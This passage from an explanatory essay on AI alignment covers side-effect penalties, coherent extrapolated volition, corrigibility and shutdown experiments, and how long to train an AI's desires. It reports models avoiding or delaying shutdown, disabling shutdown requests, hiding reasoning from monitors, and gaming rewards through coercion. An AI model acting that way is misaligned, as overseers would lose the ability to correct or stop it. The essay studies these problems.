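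The designers must also choose what to compare the world with. If they use the world as it was when the AI started work, the AI has a reason to prevent changes other people make. If they use the world as it would have been had the AI done nothing, a medical AI that saved a patient would face a penalty for every way his survival changed the future. It could reduce that penalty by making sure he died soon afterwards.

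### Pointing at values indirectly

Designers could also tell the AI how to find human values instead of listing them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

This is the most ambitious of the proposals, because the result could include values that nobody alive has thought of. If people would come to care about something after centuries of reflection, the AI would in principle already take it into account.

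The main objection is that the result depends on how designers specify the extrapolation. A Roman slave owner might turn against slavery if the AI works out what he would think after living among slaves for ten years. If it models him as cleverer but still among his friends, he might only get better at defending slavery. The order in which he learns things and how much the AI can change him before the wishes stop being his could also matter. It also matters whether the AI extrapolates the slaves' wishes at all.

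The designers have to settle these questions in advance, so the omission could reappear in the procedure. The specification trap might therefore apply to a fixed procedure as much as to a fixed list. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even people's present wishes are hard to infer from their behaviour. Nobody knows how to carry out the full extrapolation, so researchers cannot yet test it.

### Keeping correction possible

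Designers who expect to make mistakes need an AI that will let them correct those mistakes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for such a "corrigible" AI. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

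Simple incentives don't make an agent accept shutdown requests without trying to prevent or cause them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. By default, the agent ignores any request and carries on to its target. If the designers forbid ignoring requests, it makes a detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back and forth over the tile until a request arrives.

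Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, but rewards each action as though the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. These illustrative scores show the effect.

| Action | Original objective | Transformed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

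The agent receives the reward when it selects an action, so it loses nothing if it is then shut down. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this makes an objective corrigible without reducing performance. Language models given a version of this idea in their instructions were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. But the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking corrections when it can do so without losing reward, and a model may not learn the objective its developers intended.

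*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal. That would remove the conflict between finishing a task and accepting a correction, but the paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

### Do language models stop when told to?

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as serious as many researchers think. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models avoided a shutdown 88–95% of the time while solving mathematics problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the avoidance disappeared. Thorstad also argues that existing technical solutions greatly reduce performance, and leaves open whether the loss in performance is justified. Hudson claims that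 his method avoids this loss.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, at ten points in each, and asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether each request came from an authorised operator. No model complied every time. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

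Some models continued after confirming that the request was genuine. One of them, Kimi K3, checked a request and then asked for a delay because it had not submitted its finished work. In another test, the same model received a budget warning that included an explicit instruction to stop, and treated it as a reason to hurry.

The results for four of the models on the command-line tasks show how much the ability to check requests mattered. The last column covers cases where the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or other data that the model read, and the model should have continued its task.

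| Model | Failed to stop, with checking | Failed to stop, without checking | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Gemini was good at stopping, but it often stopped for anybody. An AI that accepts corrections from strangers is also unsafe, because a stranger could remove a value that its developers had included. The test covers only the first of Soares and colleagues' requirements. The models were also responding to recordings, so they might behave differently in a real shutdown.

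### How long to keep training an AI's desires

Developers who can retrain an AI must still decide when to stop. Byrnes (2025) discusses this choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers future systems that learn in two ways. One process updates their beliefs, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates their desires to fit a reward function, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

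The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. If human approval earns reward, the AI may eventually discover that it can force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Stopping the process early could leave the AI with better desires than the reward function would eventually produce. But those desires would depend on the order of the AI's early experiences, and the AI would have to work out for itself how they apply to situations it had never met.

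If the reward leaves out a value, further training could wear away any concern for it that the AI had picked up elsewhere. Stopping training would preserve that concern, but it would also preserve any bad desires.

Byrnes thinks switching off the whole process after a set time would be too crude, and that pausing it only in certain situations may be better. He believes human compassion works this way, since people learn it mostly around others but don't unlearn it when alone. He would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever find out. An AI whose reward depended only on its visible behaviour would learn that such an offer was worth accepting.

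An AI might also avoid experiences that would change its desires, much as people avoid cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. An AI that lacked respect for consent could avoid any training that would teach it that respect. Byrnes offers no solution, and describes the choice between too much and too little training as "pick your poison".

### Someone still has to notice

An AI that accepts every correction will keep doing harm until somebody corrects it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the company could see that something was wrong. If the hospital managers saw only a shorter waiting list, they would have no reason to switch their AI off, even if it would comply immediately.

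Some researchers therefore also require an AI to keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when one would help. Hudson leaves this to the objective his method starts from. But if that objective gives no weight to treating patients, it gives the AI no reason to mention that fewer of them are getting treatment. Designers could tell the AI to report anything people might object to, and a language model could probably guess much of this. It would be less likely to report a harm that neither its developers nor the people who wrote its training text had recognised.

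People outside the AI's control can look for such harms, particularly those who do not benefit from its work. The passengers on the delayed plane would have complained long before the assistant's owner did. Methods that limit optimisation also give these people more time to object, because an AI that acts cautiously and keeps to plans a person might have made will probably do less damage in the meantime.

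| Proposal | How it could protect an unlisted value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The AI avoids situations that its training didn't cover | It avoids good surprises too, and misses harms in familiar situations |
| Assistance games | The AI learns the value from what people do | It can't learn a value that none of its hypotheses can express |
| Quantilizers | The AI keeps to the better plans in a trusted set, where serious harm is rare | They give no protection against harms that are already common |
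| Side-effect penalties | The AI changes as little as possible outside its task | Designers must choose how to measure change and what to compare it with |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI acts on values that people would reach after reflection | The result depends on how designers specify the reflection |
| Corrigibility | People can add the value later | Somebody has to notice the gap, and the AI has to keep accepting corrections |
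| Limiting how far training shapes desires | The AI keeps a concern that the reward ignores | It keeps bad desires as well |
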